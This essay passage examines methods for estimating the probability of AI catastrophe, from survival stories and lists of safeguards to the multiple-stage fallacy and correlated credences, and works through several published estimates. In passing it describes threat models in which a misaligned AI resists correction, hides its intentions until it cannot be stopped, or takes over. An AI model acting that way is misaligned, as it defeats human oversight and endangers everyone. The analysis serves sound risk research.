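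Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue by boat. The relevant probability for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first doesn't. Grossi adds that the second company might learn about the castaway only from the first company's boat or from a distress signal. If the first company never sends a boat, only the distress signal remains, so a rescue by the second company becomes less likely.

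A failed attempt at one safeguard can also weaken a later one. In another of Grossi's scenarios, an accident frightens governments into trying to ban powerful AI, and research funding disappears. AI still improves, mostly by redesigning itself, and becomes extremely powerful. By then people understand it less well and have only outdated tools for controlling it. The AI might also learn from records that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and treat people as a threat.

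Grossi thinks the model leaves this out. A careful conditional credence could include it by averaging over worlds where governments tried a ban and worlds where they didn't. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban needs a separate total for each kind of world. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote about choosing between safety strategies.

### Stories missing from the list

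Grossi's deeper objection is that some of the danger can't be given a probability. He uses the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. People don't know what an attempted ban would lead to, or whether the four stories cover every way to survive.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest a fifth entry for other survival stories. Grossi replies that nobody can put a figure on it. If the moderate optimist gives this entry 50 percent, the risk halves to 3.1 percent. If the entry turns out to contain four separate stories, each at 50 percent, the risk drops to 0.39 percent. He adds that people rarely foresee what a technology will be used for. Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. He concludes that we can give the probability of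 destruction only on some assumption about the unknown stories, not as a single number or even a range.

The estimate falls from 3.1 to 0.39 percent because every item gets 50 percent, however finely the list is divided. Grossi's division of oversight has the same weakness. A person doesn't need to count the possibilities to say how surprised they would be if something not on the list saved humanity. That credence would be rough, like Carlsmith's percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside his premises, but it would not depend on the length of the list.

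Leonard Dung, who also co-wrote the analysis of alignment techniques, argues in a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a list of survival stories tends to overstate the risk, because it may leave out ways to survive. The product is then an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it may leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

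Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems that humans neither control nor share goals with. Humanity survives because if any system tried to take over, the others would resist. Similarly, no human has yet destroyed humanity, partly because nobody can do it alone and large groups are hard to organise for that purpose. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such worlds under oversight. Dung replies that the label doesn't matter, and that the number for oversight will be too low if people don't think about such worlds when they choose it. An "everything else" entry doesn't solve the problem, since people can't judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

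In a response published in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their total is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If he stays away, the reason will probably be on the list. But people have seen many guests miss parties and have never seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so the list of survival stories is more likely to have gaps.

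They are also unsure how much safety the fifth story offers. If many AIs bargain with one another, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources for humanity, whereas a single AI would either keep everything or give humanity everything. But the AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or the aligned AIs might be less capable than the others.

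Dung's upper bound also requires that each story on the list be enough for survival and that each chance of failure be correctly conditional on the earlier failures. If someone adjusts too little for those failures, the product can be too low even though some survival stories are missing.

### An estimate of 2.6 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made such an estimate while reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He lists five safeguards and multiplies 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 to get a 2.6 percent risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The estimate has no time limit and excludes the risk that people use AI to cause such a catastrophe, which he puts at about 8 percent. He finds 2.6 percent alarming, and calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have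 studied the subject.

The second and third columns of the table give his figures. The last two columns use invented figures for the third and fourth safeguards.

| Safeguard | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all so far fail | Chance it works (invented) | Chance that all so far fail (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
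| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% | 40% | 16.2% |
| People see near misses and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% | 45% | 8.9% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% | 20% | 7.1% |

A reader of the review asked why he had combined the figures as though they were independent. He hadn't intended to, since he states that each figure is conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a better objection in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, arguing that calling a number conditional doesn't ensure that the person has adjusted it enough for the condition.

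Harms's best evidence comes from the reasons the blogger gives for the third safeguard. They include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and testing that its friendliness carries over to many environments. But ordinary training uses these methods, and anyone judging the third safeguard has already assumed that ordinary training failed, so Harms calls this double counting. The objection doesn't apply to some of the other reasons, such as building a lie detector for AI or setting traps in which a system wrongly believes it can act in the real world.

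Harms finds the same problem with the fifth safeguard. The blogger thinks AI might be unable to kill everyone partly because it would need to run experiments too conspicuous to hide. But by that point he has already assumed that near misses didn't lead people to shut the AI down, and people who didn't act on those may not stop a suspicious experiment either.

The invented columns can be read as 1,000 possible worlds, with easy alignment in 750 and hard alignment in 250. Ordinary training works in 90 percent of the easy worlds and 10 percent of the hard ones, while better methods work in 85 percent and 25 percent, so each works in 70 percent of worlds overall. Ordinary training fails in 75 easy worlds and 225 hard ones. Better methods work in about 64 of those easy worlds and 56 of those hard ones. They therefore succeed in 120 of the 300 worlds where humanity needs them, or 40 percent, compared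 with 70 percent overall.

Keeping the 70 percent figure would mean using the unconditional credence. In the table, the fourth safeguard falls from 60 to 45 percent on the assumption that AI which has resisted two rounds of correction is also better at hiding its intentions. These two changes raise the total to 7.1 percent, almost three times the blogger's figure. The second change is less certain than the first, because failed training also gives people more misbehaviour to notice, which could make a shutdown more likely.

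The blogger anticipated being accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepts that people commit it, but thinks this doesn't discredit every estimate made in stages, because people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. He says he explicitly conditions on the other safeguards failing. Even if AI agents exist, ordinary training has failed and there have been no warning shots, he thinks it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. Even if ordinary training fails, he thinks it reasonably likely that researchers will solve alignment.

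He contrasts the argument for AI catastrophe with Silver's forecast about Trump, where passing the first three stages made it very likely that Trump would pass them all. He sees no such pattern in the AI argument, so he counts its many controversial steps as a reason for scepticism.

This defence answers the charge that he multiplied unconditional credences. It is harder to tell whether he updated enough, since 70 percent could be a carefully lowered figure or a first impression. One check is to ask what chance he would have given better methods before supposing that ordinary training had failed. In the invented example, ending at 70 percent requires better methods to work in, say, 95 percent of the easy worlds and 62 percent of the hard ones, which means starting at 87 percent overall. If he would have started that high, his number is consistent with a link as strong as the one in the example,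 but if he would have started at 70 percent, he must think that the failure of ordinary training is almost no evidence of how hard alignment is.

Harms suggests merging the second and third safeguards, which gives a 91 percent chance that alignment succeeds through at least one of them. The total is unchanged, but it is easier to judge whether 91 percent is believable than whether two separate figures of 70 percent are.

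The blogger's fallback argument is that even if expert disagreement leaves someone unsure about every step, they will still end up with a low total, since 50 percent on each of five steps gives about 3 percent. This is the weakest part of his case, because the low total comes from the number of steps. Harms parodies the argument by dividing the next hundred years into single years. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence that year. Doing the same for every year gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the century. Yet if humanity had lived safely alongside superintelligence until 2092, its chance of surviving 2093 should be much better than 99 percent.

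Harms would keep only two stages: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might turn out fine. On the blogger's numbers, the risk once someone builds it is 2.6 / 0.9, or 2.9 percent. Harms thinks anyone who puts this below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed. He also notes that the total leaves out dangers that remain when most systems are aligned, such as a single rogue AI with a weapon that cannot be defended against, or people gradually losing influence to AI that outcompetes them. If he is right, some of the five safeguards are not enough for survival by themselves, and the 2.6 percent is not an upper bound.

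### Things that must all go right

A list of safeguards gives several ways humanity could survive. Soares thinks survival requires several things at once, and illustrates this with three requirements and a 22.5 percent chance of meeting them all. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says the hard task is to reconcile a list of everything catastrophe requires with a list of everything survival requires. Rewriting the catastrophe list as a set of ways to be safe doesn't do this, because the numbers come from the same judgements.

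Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements. If the chance of survival with at least one missing were 30 percent, for example, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46 percent. Soares's illustration therefore supports a high risk only if survival is very unlikely when any requirement is missing.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, reached a similar view by thinking about board games, where good players look for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, he thinks people should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that would disempower humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture a particular AI taking over, and Lifland thinks this makes them underrate the number of developers who all have to avoid disaster. He also thinks a safe state may be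 so hard to reach that some premises deserve very high credences, which people are reluctant to give. His own six credences were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to 30 percent.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for such a state. But he thought that estimating the chance of an ideal future would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those issues were outside the project's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

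Requirements can also be linked, and ignoring the links makes survival look too unlikely. If Soares's three credences are unconditional, the chance that all three requirements are met could be as high as 50 percent, his credence in the least likely one. The effect is clearer with Lifland's developers. Suppose ten companies each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster at any one would be fatal. Humanity has a 35 percent chance of surviving if the companies' chances are independent, but a 90 percent chance if one shared fact decides whether they all succeed or all fail.

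An online dialogue between an invented pessimist and optimist directs the multiple-stage objection at the pessimist. The pessimist argues that people can correct an AI only while it is weaker than they are, and that perhaps two dozen things will change once it is stronger. Even if researchers foresee three quarters of these changes, the pessimist says, some of their solutions will fail on the first real attempt, and they will face some problems they never foresaw.

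The optimist asks whether this argument commits the fallacy that pessimists complain about. Suppose an event is really 90 percent likely, and someone describes it as 24 things that must all happen. If they give each one 95 percent and treat them as independent, they get 29 percent. To get 90 percent, they would have to give each one about 99.6 percent, which sounds wildly overconfident. A program that draws pictures people like has to get hands, birds, colours and composition right, so by the pessimist's reasoning it should also be almost impossible to build. Such programs exist because a single ability to learn from examples supplies all these skills.

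The pessimist calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it. A better reply would be that people can correct an AI's drawings of hands thousands of times, but may have no chance to correct a failure once the AI is stronger than they are. That is a reason to lower the credence in each of the 24 things, but they would still be linked. The optimist's case rests on generalization, which is how a trained system applies what it has learned to new situations, and this could affect all 24 at once.

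As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that good behaviour generalizes well. If it does, each of the 24 things has a 99.9 percent chance of going right, and if it doesn't, each has a 90 percent chance. Each thing then has about a 95 percent chance overall, and treating them as independent gives a 29 percent chance that all 24 go right. The correct figure is 53 percent, the average of 97.6 percent if good behaviour generalizes well and 8.0 percent if it doesn't.

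One commenter on the dialogue suggested a way to judge such links from evidence. If a team keeps solving problems only after they appear, each new repair is a reason to doubt that it will prevent the next problem. If the team has a record of preventing problems, or if the systems don't produce any, there is some reason to expect the same when the stakes are higher.

The inequality that applies to Carlsmith's premises also applies to both kinds of list. A factor that makes several events more likely together raises the chance that all of them happen. This raises the risk when the events are failures of safeguards and lowers it when they are successes that survival requires. Someone who treats the items as independent will therefore underestimate the risk when working from a list of safeguards and overestimate it when working from a list of requirements.

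Many real lists contain both. Harms notes that the blogger's fourth safeguard works only if the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite to stop it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80 percent for each step, the safeguard works a third of the time instead of 60 percent, and the blogger's total risk estimate rises from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. But a frightening enough event would make people likelier to notice, unite and support a ban, so if the 80 percent figures are unconditional, all five steps together should have a better than one-in-three chance. If alignment is hard, this safeguard could still fail in the same worlds as the second and third, because the AI might be able to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.
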